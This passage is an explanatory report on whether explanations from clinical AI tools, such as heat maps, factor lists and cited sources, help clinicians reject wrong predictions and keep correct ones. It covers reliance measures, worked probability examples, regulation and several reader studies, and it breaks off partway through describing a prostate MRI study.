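# Do explanations make clinicians' disagreements with AI predictions more accurate?

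## What counts as a good or a bad disagreement with a model

Clinical decision support is software that helps a health professional decide what to do for a patient. Conventional systems match the patient's details against a store of medical knowledge, for example to warn a doctor who enters a prescription about a drug interaction. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these from AI systems, which apply a model learned from earlier patients' data. The output may be a diagnosis, a risk score or a suggested treatment. Here, "prediction" covers all of these, including the diagnosis of a disease the patient already has. The clinician usually makes the final decision.

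Many of these tools show more than a prediction. A model that reads chest X-rays may produce a heat map, which colours the part of the lung that most influenced its output. A sepsis score may come with the factors that raised or lowered it, such as a high lactate and a falling blood pressure. A skin-lesion classifier may retrieve photographs of similar lesions with a known diagnosis. Language models can write out a chain of reasoning, or cite a guideline or a paper. This report calls all of these "model evidence" or "explanations", though they differ in kind. For example, a heat map should show what drove the output, while a cited paper should support the answer whether or not it influenced the model.

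Amann and colleagues also separate explanations of how a system works in general, such as a ranking of the inputs that matter most overall, from explanations of one patient's prediction. They propose the second kind as a safeguard because only it could show a clinician that the prediction for a particular patient looks wrong. The hope is that clinicians who see the evidence behind a prediction will reject it when it is wrong and follow it when it is right.

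Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, put 46 physicians in dermatology in this position. In one written case, the physicians had to decide whether a patient's rosacea, a chronic disease of the facial skin, was erythematotelangiectatic, with lasting redness and visible small vessels, or papulopustular, with bumps and pus-filled spots. They first answered alone. They then saw the answer of CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and the source it cited. They judged whether the source supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. This was a vignette study, in which clinicians decide on written or imaged cases and nobody treats a patient.

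Suppose the physician first chose the papulopustular form, and CORA's answer is the other form, with a cited passage that looks relevant. Switching is good if CORA is right and bad if it is wrong, but the physician does not know which. To find out whether the citation helped, researchers have to look at many such cases and separate the good decisions from the bad ones.

### Sorting the departures

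A departure is a final decision that differs from the model's prediction. It is helpful when the prediction was wrong and the clinician's decision is right, and harmful when the prediction was correct. A harmful departure is also called under-reliance on the model, while accepting a wrong prediction is called over-reliance. "Harmful" refers only to the accuracy of the decision, so a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy each count as one harmful departure, even though their consequences for the patient differ.

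These categories are enough for yes-or-no questions, because a clinician who rejects a wrong "yes" arrives at the correct "no". Most medical questions have more than two possible answers. A clinician may reject a model's wrong diagnosis of psoriasis but settle on eczema when the patient has a fungal infection. That departure is neither helpful nor harmful, because the final diagnosis is still wrong. A study that counts every rejection of a wrong prediction as a success will therefore overstate how much an explanation helped.

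So far the sorting compares the final decision with the prediction and ignores what the clinician would have decided alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to that omission. When a clinician's final answer matches a correct prediction, the clinician may have weighed the advice and accepted it, or may already have held the same view. Errors are ambiguous in the same way. They describe a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it because of wrong advice. Another physician who would have missed the cancer anyway makes the same final error, but the advice caused only the first physician's error.

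Their remedy is to ask for a first answer before showing the advice. The first answer, the prediction and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists these combinations under the competing definitions in the literature. Two of these definitions are widely used: the traditional one, which uses only the prediction and the final decision, and that of Schemmer and colleagues.

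| First answer | Prediction | Final decision | Traditional label | Label of Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | left out |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | left out |
| wrong | correct | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | correct | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
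| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
| right | correct | wrong | under-reliance | left out |
| right | correct | right | appropriate reliance | left out |

The traditional label fits the top row poorly. If clinician and model are both wrong at the start and the clinician ends wrong, the clinician may have followed the model or may have stuck to a different mistake, and only following the model is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues drop this row, along with every other row in which the first answer and the prediction agree. They reason that if the first answer, the prediction and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell which answer the clinician relied on. If two wrong answers led to a right one, they would call that collaboration rather than reliance.

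Four rows remain, and they give two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the model right:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases in which the clinician switched to the model's correct answer}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first answer and a correct prediction}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the clinician was first right and the model wrong:

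$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases in which the clinician kept the right first answer}}{\text{all cases with a right first answer and a wrong prediction}}$$

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A clinician who always adopts the model's answer scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a clinician who never does scores the reverse. Neither measure can be calculated without the clinician's first answer, since both denominators depend on it.

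Chanda and colleagues applied the formulas to the 736 decisions in their study. In 171 of them, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician switched in 110, for a RAIR of 64.3%. In 48, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31, for an RSR of 64.6%. Together the two measures use 219 decisions, under a third of the total. Subtraction from the published counts gives another 44 decisions in which the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, all of which ended wrong. Both formulas exclude these. That is defensible for measuring reliance, but the cases matter for judging whether physicians with an explanation get the diagnosis right.

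Recording a first answer has become normal in research. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, in medicine and elsewhere, used such a two-step procedure. (The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 as well, which is a reason for caution about carrying any of the results over to clinicians.)

### Following more and discriminating better

An invented example shows why average accuracy cannot show whether an explanation improved clinicians' disagreements with a model. Clinicians decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases with a model that is right in 800. They do this once without explanations, once with explanation A, and once with explanation B.

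| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful departures (from 800 correct predictions) | 160 | 80 | 120 |
| Helpful departures (from 200 wrong predictions) | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 140 | 170 | 110 |
| Right final decisions | 700 (70%) | 750 (75%) | 770 (77%) |
| Share of departures that are right | 27% | 27% | 43% |

The accuracy figures come from one line of arithmetic. If clinicians always followed the model they would be right 800 times. Each harmful departure takes one away and each helpful departure adds one:

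$$\text{right decisions}=800-\text{harmful departures}+\text{helpful departures}$$

Without explanations that is 800 − 160 + 60 = 700.

Explanation A raises accuracy by five points, but it doesn't make clinicians better at choosing when to disagree with the model. They disagree half as often with the explanation, and 27% of their disagreements are right, the same share as without it. Cancelling a random half of the 220 disagreements they make without an explanation would, on average, leave the same 80 harmful and 30 helpful ones. With the explanation, clinicians also accept more of the model's wrong predictions, 170 instead of 140.

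Clinicians reject nearly as many predictions with explanation B as with no explanation (210 against 220), but more of the predictions they reject are wrong. Without an explanation, they reject 20% of correct predictions and 30% of wrong ones, so they are 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong prediction as a correct one. With explanation A, the rates fall to 10% and 15%, and the ratio is unchanged. With explanation B, they are 15% and 45%, a ratio of three. This ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones is called discrimination, and it is separate from how often clinicians follow the model overall.

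The share of departures that are right needs careful comparison across models, because it depends partly on how often each model is wrong. In the example, the model is wrong in 20% of cases, so clinicians who departed at random would be right in 20% of their departures, and 27% is a poor result. If the model were right 950 times in 1,000 and clinicians still rejected 20% of its right predictions and 30% of its wrong ones, only 7% of their departures would be right. With the rejection rates under B, 14% would be. In a study of an excellent model, clinicians can therefore have a low share of right departures and still distinguish right predictions from wrong ones fairly well.

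The clinicians in all three columns also do worse than the model alone, which scores 80%. When cases are yes-or-no and all errors count equally, clinicians beat the model's accuracy only if more than half of their disagreements with it are right, and even B falls short of that.

Schoeffer's *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* makes the general point that people who follow a model blindly can become more accurate by following it more often, without getting better at spotting its errors. On yes-or-no cases, this holds whenever the model is right more than half the time. Two interventions can also raise accuracy by the same amount even if one makes people follow the model more and the other makes them follow it less. In the example, an explanation that left the 160 harmful departures unchanged and raised the helpful ones from 60 to 110 would reach 75% accuracy, as A does,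 but clinicians would follow the model less than before.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something close to explanation A in an experiment that compared advice with and without natural-language explanations. The advice came from a model that combines several kinds of data. Explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

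RAIR and RSR can reveal this pattern, because an explanation that merely makes people follow the model more should raise RAIR and lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found both changes with explanations that showed examples. RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than with explanations that listed features, and RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than with no explanation. Those intervals are very wide, and the two comparisons have different baselines, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

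Schemmer and colleagues interpret their own experiment more optimistically. They asked 200 people, recruited online, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong half the time by design. Highlighting the words behind the advice raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change well within chance. They conclude that participants didn't simply follow the advice more often, because RSR would otherwise have fallen significantly. The data are too imprecise to support that inference, since each figure has a standard error of about 3 points and the true fall in RSR could be about as large as the rise in RAIR.

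A more formal separation comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They start from a contradiction that explanation A reproduces. The clinicians under A score below the model alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet 170 of their 250 errors are wrong predictions that they followed, which suggests that they should follow it less. Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the model, given that the person's own answer differs from it. Then they imagine an ideal decision-maker who must follow the model exactly as often as the real person does, but who follows it in the cases where its advantage over the person is greatest. Write $B$ for the real person's expected score, $R^m$ for the score of this constrained ideal, and $R$ for the score of an ideal who may follow as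 often as is best. Two losses result:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{\Delta}\qquad\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{\Delta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the most that an ideal combination of person and model could add to the better of the two working alone. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from following it at the right rate but in the wrong cases. The scores can also give a missed cancer more weight than a false alarm, unlike a plain count of departures from the model.

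They also object that the usual count judges clinicians in hindsight. It treats every rejection of a correct prediction as the same error, whether the model and the clinician were about equally likely to be right or the model was far more likely to be right, though only the second case is bad judgement. The objection is fair, but estimating those probabilities takes a lot of data, and counts of helpful and harmful departures are still the figures most readers can check.

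### Prevented and newly caused errors

Explanation B reduces harmful departures from 160 to 120, a net fall of 40. It could have prevented 40 harmful departures and caused none. It could equally have prevented 80 and caused 40 new ones, by leading clinicians to reject correct predictions they used to follow. The 80 remaining from the original 160 and the 40 new ones would also total 120.

The hospital's accuracy statistics are identical in the two scenarios, but in one of them the explanation misled the clinicians of 40 patients who would have been judged correctly without it. The remedy also differs, because a designer who knew about these 40 patients could look for the feature of the explanation that misled their clinicians.

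Telling the stories apart is hard because a clinician cannot judge the same case afresh twice. A trial that gives the explanation to one group and withholds it from another measures the net change. From the totals alone, the number of new harmful departures caused under B could be anywhere from 0 to 120, and the number prevented would always be 40 higher. Clinicians' first answers, given before they see the advice, narrow this range somewhat. They show when a clinician abandoned a right answer after seeing the advice and its explanation together, but not what that clinician would have done with the prediction alone.

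### The assumption in the law

American law gives access to the reasons behind a recommendation a definite role. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. (FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices in the United States.) To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, so a tool that draws heat maps on scans stays a device however well it explains itself. It must work from medical information, and it must support a professional's decision or offer recommendations. The fourth criterion is the one that concerns explanations. In the wording that Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives, the software must aim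 to let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that "it is not the intent that the HCP rely primarily" on them. (HCP means healthcare professional, and Covington is a law firm.)

FDA officials gave two examples of how they read the criteria at a town hall in March 2026 (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The first is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software if it gives the one clinically appropriate output and meets the remaining criteria. Software that makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion and remains under FDA's oversight. The officials cited automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough,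 which they expect to increase when a decision is urgent and there is no time to consider other information.

The agency does not assume that showing the basis for a recommendation is always enough. It considers urgency and the level of automation, and it advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overload. But the criterion concerns what the software enables a professional to review, and it does not require professionals to catch wrong recommendations at any particular rate. Under its wording, software with explanation A and software with explanation B could both qualify.

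The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An overseer protects patients from a wrong prediction only by rejecting it, and this does little good if the overseer rejects correct predictions just as readily. Before the Act, Amann and colleagues concluded that leaving explanations out of decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine and may damage individual and public health. They based this on conceptual and ethical analysis, and did not measure whether clinicians who see explanations catch more of a model's errors.

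## Why evidence could sharpen or blunt a clinician's judgement

Psychologists argued about when a person should overrule a statistical prediction long before medical AI existed. In 1942 the American psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group frequencies to individuals. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he argued, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, that delinquent either will or won't offend again, and someone who knew all the causes in his case could predict which.

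Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), agreed that every case is unique. But nobody knows all the causes in a case, so the frequency of an outcome in similar cases is often the best guide. Meehl also gave an example in which a person should overrule the formula. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he broke his leg this morning. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare in the data. The observer is certain that the leg is broken, and nearly certain that the man will therefore not go.

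Doctors on the ward sometimes know an important fact that a model doesn't take into account. Suppose a sepsis score flags a patient as deteriorating, and the list beside it shows high lactate as the main factor. The doctor knows that the patient had a convulsion half an hour ago, which can raise lactate without any infection, but the score has no input for convulsions. The list helps the doctor judge the warning because it shows how much of the score came from the lactate.

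Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989) and found that clinicians see too many such exceptions. When clinicians could see a formula's conclusion and were free to change it, they made more wrong corrections than right ones. Most of the facts clinicians treat as grounds for an exception are much weaker evidence than a broken leg. A patient who seems unusually anxious may have a different outlook from the average patient, but it is hard to say how different, and the formula may already capture part of the effect through other variables. A list of factors could therefore help the clinician notice a decisive fact that the model lacks, or it could just give them more things to object to.

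### When to depart

If accuracy is the aim, a clinician should depart only when their own answer is likelier to be right than the model's, given all the evidence:

$$P(\text{own answer right}\mid E)>P(\text{model's answer right}\mid E)$$

Here $E$ includes what the clinician knows about the patient, how often the model is right on similar patients, and the explanation. For a yes-or-no question, the rule means departing from the model's answer when it has less than a 50% chance of being right. With several possible diagnoses, the clinician should sometimes keep the model's even though it is probably wrong, for example when it has a 40% chance of being right and the clinician's own has a 30% chance.

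An explanation can improve these decisions only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. Take a model that is right 80% of the time, with explanations that look odd to clinicians in 40% of wrong cases and 10% of correct ones. Among 1,000 patients, 80 of the 800 correct predictions and 80 of the 200 wrong ones come with an odd explanation. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared,

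$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{odd})=\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.4}=0.5$$

Seeing an odd explanation should lower the clinician's confidence in the prediction from 80% to 50%. If explanations looked odd in 20% of cases whether the prediction was correct or wrong, the same calculation would leave confidence at 80%. The oddness would then carry no information, and a clinician who disagreed with the prediction because of it would do no better than by picking cases at random.

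If the model were right 95% of the time and explanations looked odd at the same 40% and 10% rates, an odd-looking explanation would lower the chance that the prediction is right only to 83%. Clinicians should then still follow the prediction unless they have other grounds for doubt.

Usually they do have another ground, namely their own reading of the case. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and a clinician working alone is right 75% of the time. Suppose too that the clinician's errors are independent of the model's, and that how odd an explanation looks doesn't depend on the clinician's own answer. Using the 80% model and the 40% and 10% rates, four policies give these results:

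| The clinician departs when | Harmful departures | Helpful departures | Right decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| their own answer differs | 200 | 150 | 750 |
| the explanation looks odd | 80 | 80 | 800 |
| their own answer differs and the explanation looks odd | 20 | 60 | 840 |

A clinician has good enough reason to depart from the AI's prediction only when they disagree with it and the explanation looks odd. With the uninformative explanation, which looks odd in 20% of cases whether the prediction is right or wrong, that policy (the bottom row) would produce 40 harmful departures, 30 helpful ones and 790 right decisions.

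The gain in the bottom row disappears if the clinician finds the explanation odd *because* they already disagree with the prediction. In the extreme case, explanations look odd whenever the clinician disagrees with the prediction and sensible whenever they agree. The clinician then departs from the prediction at every disagreement and makes 750 right decisions, the same as without explanations, but probably with more confidence. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept that users of explanations are prone to it. They reply that researchers also misuse p-values, yet nobody thinks this is a good reason to abandon significance tests, and they recommend training. The comparison is a reason not to give up on explanations, but it doesn't show that trained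 clinicians avoid the bias.

Explanations could also be equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers have modelled this danger for persuasive written reasoning and tested it on medical students. Worse, explanations could be more convincing when the answer is wrong. If they looked odd for 20% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, an odd explanation would raise the chance that the model is right to 89%, and a clinician who rejected a yes-or-no prediction because of it would usually be wrong.

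### The dispute over faithful explanations

Real explanations resemble the informative ones in this arithmetic only if they show the causes of a model's errors. Amann and colleagues expect this mostly for systematic errors, which arise when the patients in the training data differ from those the model is used on. They describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that identified high-risk patients from X-rays but performed much worse elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its intensive-care patients. An explanation that pointed to traces of the machine instead of the patient's anatomy would reveal the fault.

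They offer this mainly as a check for developers, who can look at many images before the tool reaches a hospital. But they also expect explanations to help a clinician who disagrees with the model find out which is wrong. A model can also weigh all the right factors and still be wrong about the patient. They concede that such random errors, which they trace to noise and recording mistakes in medical data, are much harder to identify.

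Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues are more pessimistic in "The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care". According to Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, explanations can help describe a model's general behaviour but not judge an individual prediction. Users often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible, and rely on unsupported intuition instead. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. This would keep the use Amann and colleagues describe for developers but drop the one they propose for the bedside.

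Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection applies mainly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the clinician sees a kidney, but nobody knows whether the model's output depended on the kidney's shape or on an irrelevant pattern in the same place. An entry in a health record has a clear meaning, so if the explanation singles out a patient's body-mass index and glucose, a clinician may be able to judge whether the prediction is sensible, and can weigh this against other test results as usual.

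A factor with a clear meaning can still mislead. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may take a factor for a cause when the model has only found a correlation. For example, a history of asthma might lower a patient's predicted risk of dying from pneumonia because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more intensively. A clinician who reads asthma as a cause would find this absurd, but the prediction may be accurate, and departing from it for that reason would then be harmful.

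Even a sensible list of factors may misreport what the model did. With a simple model, such as a short scoring formula, the explanation can be the formula itself. For a large neural network, developers usually add a second method that approximates the reasons afterwards, producing a post hoc explanation. Post hoc methods don't guarantee a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what actually drove the output. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* argues that current methods cannot give a clinician the reasons behind the prediction for an individual patient. Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), caution against requiring explanations of black-box models, since at present this means requiring post hoc ones. They say these give users "ersatz understanding", a phrase quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's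 pros 'not what they appear'*. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still lists instability and limited fidelity to the model among the weaknesses of current methods.

In the sepsis example, the doctor discounts the score because the list shows lactate as the reason for it. If the patient's blood pressure and breathing rate actually raised the score, the doctor has dismissed a sound warning because the list was wrong.

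Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, nevertheless call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decisions of this kind. They cite two studies that found no significant difference in people's decisions between models that are interpretable by design and models with post hoc explanations. They judge an explanation by whether it helps the user check the answer.

The disagreement is partly about what the clinician is checking. A doctor who discounts a score because of the reasons given for it needs those to be the reasons the model actually used. But a heat map that draws a radiologist's attention to a small nodule can be useful even if the nodule didn't affect the model's output, because the radiologist can see the nodule on the scan. A faithful explanation also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, since a heat map may accurately show that the output depended on the nodule even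 when the model has called a malignant nodule benign.

### Checking the answer itself

Fok and Weld claim that explanations help a person working with a model outperform either one alone only to the extent that the explanations let the person verify the model's answer. Their main example is a model that judges whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, the user can only trust the model's "yes" or solve the maze. If the model also highlights a path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many such problems, whose solutions can be checked quickly but may take an enormous search to find.

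A highlighted path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall never accompanies a wrong "yes", so by Bayes' rule a user who has traced one can be certain that "yes" is correct. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is bad, but "yes" may still be correct because another path may exist.

Medical predictions differ in how easily a clinician can check them. If a model predicts a fracture and marks the place, a radiologist can look for the break there. If it predicts no fracture, no single mark can prove this, so the radiologist has to search the whole image. A prediction that a patient will have a heart attack within five years cannot be checked when it is made, however many factors are listed with it. Fok and Weld include medical applications among the tasks in which the usual explanations do not allow verification. They think a list of important factors tends either to match the user's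 intuition, which invites confirmation bias, or to contradict it, in which case the user explains the difference away. At best, the list reveals a glaring fault in how the model reached its answer.

Their evidence is a table of 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation didn't let people verify the model's answer, and the team of person and model didn't outperform both the person alone and the model alone. In five, one using mazes and four using question answering, the explanation did allow verification and the team outperformed both. In the remaining three, the team outperformed both without an explanation that allowed verification, but it also did so when people saw only the model's answers and confidence.

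The fit is perfect, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations count as verifiable after the experiments' results were public, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Only one of the 29 comparisons is medical, a study of sepsis treatment in which explanations did not produce a better team. The standard is also demanding, because the team must beat both the person and the model. Explanation B from the previous section would count as a failure in the table because clinicians who saw it still scored below the model, even though they discriminated much better than without it. Fok and Weld may therefore be right about what it takes to beat a good model but underestimate how much weaker evidence can improve the quality of disagreements.

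Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a way for physicians to verify a model's diagnoses of chest X-rays. In the study, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed twelve images from a list of 14 options. For some images they saw only the model's diagnosis. For others they also saw four X-rays to compare with the patient's, in which other physicians had confirmed the disease the model named. When the model was right, physicians chose the correct diagnosis 69% of the time with the four examples and 64% with the model's diagnosis alone. When it was wrong, they were right 27% of the time with or without the examples.

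The five-point difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. The images that the model got wrong were also hard for physicians without AI, who were right on only 24% of them. So the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no evidence that the examples helped physicians reject wrong diagnoses. The design may be too unlike a maze to test the theory well. Four typical examples of a collapsed lung show what one looks like, but the physician still has to decide whether this patient's X-ray resembles them.

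### The cost of checking

An explanation that lets clinicians check an answer helps only if they check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice. People can accept the model's answer, which takes no effort, or engage with the task by doing it themselves or verifying the answer. They weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of each strategy against what they expect to gain from it.

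On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit because the explanations did not save people any work. To check a model's written reasoning about a passage, a reader has to reread the passage, and by then could have answered the question themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance more as the task became harder and as the explanation became easier to understand.

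In five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, they followed them less often when they had explanations. Explanations that took less effort to check reduced over-reliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. In the last experiment, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

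These results show that over-reliance can vary, at least in mazes. But the participants weren't clinicians, and anyone who makes the effort to check a path through a maze finds out whether it works, which isn't true of most medical tasks. A doctor could study a heat map for ten minutes and still not know whether the prediction is right. Extra time or motivation can't help if the explanation looks much the same when the model is wrong.

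On this account, each check is worth less as the model improves, so a busy clinician has more reason to stop checking. If a model is wrong in one case in five and each check takes three minutes, a clinician who checks every prediction spends an average of 15 minutes for each wrong one. If the model is wrong in one case in twenty, that rises to an hour. Amann and colleagues themselves say that physicians will rarely have time to analyse in depth why they and the system disagree.

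### Predictions that experiments can test

The accounts lead to different expectations about helpful and harmful departures:

1. If explanations merely make clinicians trust the model more, both kinds of departure should fall in about the same proportion. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, in one case whatever its quality. Researchers can test for this by showing some clinicians an explanation that belongs to a different patient. If they depart just as often, and in the same cases, they are not using the content.
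2. If Amann and colleagues are right, explanations should add more helpful departures when researchers build a systematic fault into the model than when they scatter the same number of errors at random. There is already one discouraging result, an experiment in which heat maps failed to expose a biased model to clinicians.
3. If Cinà and colleagues are right about images, lists of factors from the health record should improve discrimination more than heat maps do.
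4. On Fok and Weld's account, explanations should help most when clinicians can see the finding or read the source for themselves, and least when the prediction concerns the future. Replacing a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one should matter little as long as the answer stays equally easy to check.
5. If confirmation bias dominates, clinicians should find explanations odd mainly when the prediction contradicts their first answer, about equally often whether the prediction is right or wrong. Only experiments that record a first answer can detect this.
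6. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account implies that clinicians will accept fewer wrong predictions when a case is hard and its explanation is quick to check. This is difficult to test in medicine, because whatever makes an X-ray hard to read often makes a heat map on it hard to check as well. In a maze, researchers can vary the two separately.

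## How often clinicians are right when they reject a prediction

Clinicians are sometimes right to reject predictions that come without an explanation, so the benefit of explanations should be judged against that baseline. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) give unusually complete counts of such disagreements in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. They asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 endoscopic photographs of eardrums from a hospital in Seoul as chronic otitis media (a perforated eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) or neither. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same images in a new order, with a model's diagnosis beside each but no confidence score or heat map. The model was right on 95 of the 100 images.

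In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's first answer differed from the model's. The doctors accepted the model's answer in 395 of these, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were right. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33, or 31.7%.

| | Otology professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the model | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% | 64.1% |
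| First answer differed from the model's | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 | 499 of 1,300 |
| Then accepted the model's answer | 50 (66%) | 157 (84%) | 188 (80%) | 395 (79%) |
| Right after accepting | 48 of 50 (96%) | 152 of 157 (97%) | 179 of 188 (95%) | 379 of 395 (96%) |
| Right after rejecting | 11 of 26 (42%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 8 of 48 (17%) | 33 of 104 (32%) |
| Right with the model | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% | 90.1% |

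The 32% success rate is better than it sounds, because the doctor's first answer was right in only about 9% of the 499 disagreements (calculated by subtraction from the published counts). If the doctors had picked at random which first answers to keep, they would have been right about 9% of the time, so they chose their rejections with some skill.

The junior residents knew less about ears, so their 17% doesn't necessarily mean they were worse at judging the model. When they disagreed with the model, their first answer was right in at most 7% of cases, while the professors' was right in at least 14%. The professors were the most accurate group without the model, but the senior residents were more accurate than the professors with it. The professors rejected the model's answer twice as often as the senior residents did, and their rejections were not right more often.

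The 104 rejections leave out 33 readings in which the doctor and the model first agreed on the right diagnosis, but the doctor gave a wrong one three months later. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to the doctors' own inconsistency (the median reading took three seconds). If these readings are included, about a quarter of the doctors' departures from the model's diagnosis were right.

Even so, the doctors were fairly good at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. They disagreed with about 8% of the correct predictions, and they reached the right diagnosis in more than half of the 65 readings in which the model was wrong. But those 65 readings came from only five images. Yi and colleagues had also excluded every image on which their two expert annotators disagreed, which probably removed many of the cases that are hard for both models and doctors.

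### Good advice turned down

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, AAAI conference, 2026) pooled six studies with over 300 medical professionals. The clinicians read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy images or video. They gave a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's advice, and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was right 78% to 80% of the time in the five studies for which the paper states its accuracy. Clinicians' accuracy rose by an average of 2 percentage points according to the abstract and 3.5 according to the pooled results. The gain ranged from about 1 point for knee MRI to 9 for spinal X-rays.

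Cabitza and colleagues' headline figure is that clinicians relied on the AI appropriately in only 28% of cases. This figure understates how well the clinicians did. When a clinician is right from the start and the AI agrees, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence then rises. A clinician who started at the top of the six-point confidence scale can't meet that condition.

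The paper's other measures are more informative. Clinicians who were wrong at first and received correct advice took it about a third of the time. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer more than four times in five. The text and the summary table give somewhat different pooled values for both measures, but both sets support the paper's conclusion that rejecting correct advice was the larger problem.

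The spinal X-rays were an exception. The seven specialists usually followed the AI's advice when it was correct, and their accuracy rose even though the AI was less accurate than they were. On a yes-or-no question, switching to a less accurate adviser's answer in randomly chosen disagreements would lower accuracy. The specialists therefore seem to have chosen well when to switch, unless a second look at the image helped them instead. The sample was only 12 images. It also isn't a clean baseline for advice without explanations, because the data come from an earlier evaluation of heat maps, and Cabitza and colleagues don't report what accompanied the advice in each study.

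Radiologists reading prostate scans were even more reluctant to change their answers. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists each read 75 MRI scans from patients whose biopsies had confirmed or ruled out cancer. They gave their own answer first, then saw the model's prediction of "cancer" or "no cancer", with an outline of any suspected tumour. The outline is minimal evidence for the prediction, since it shows where the model located the cancer but not why.

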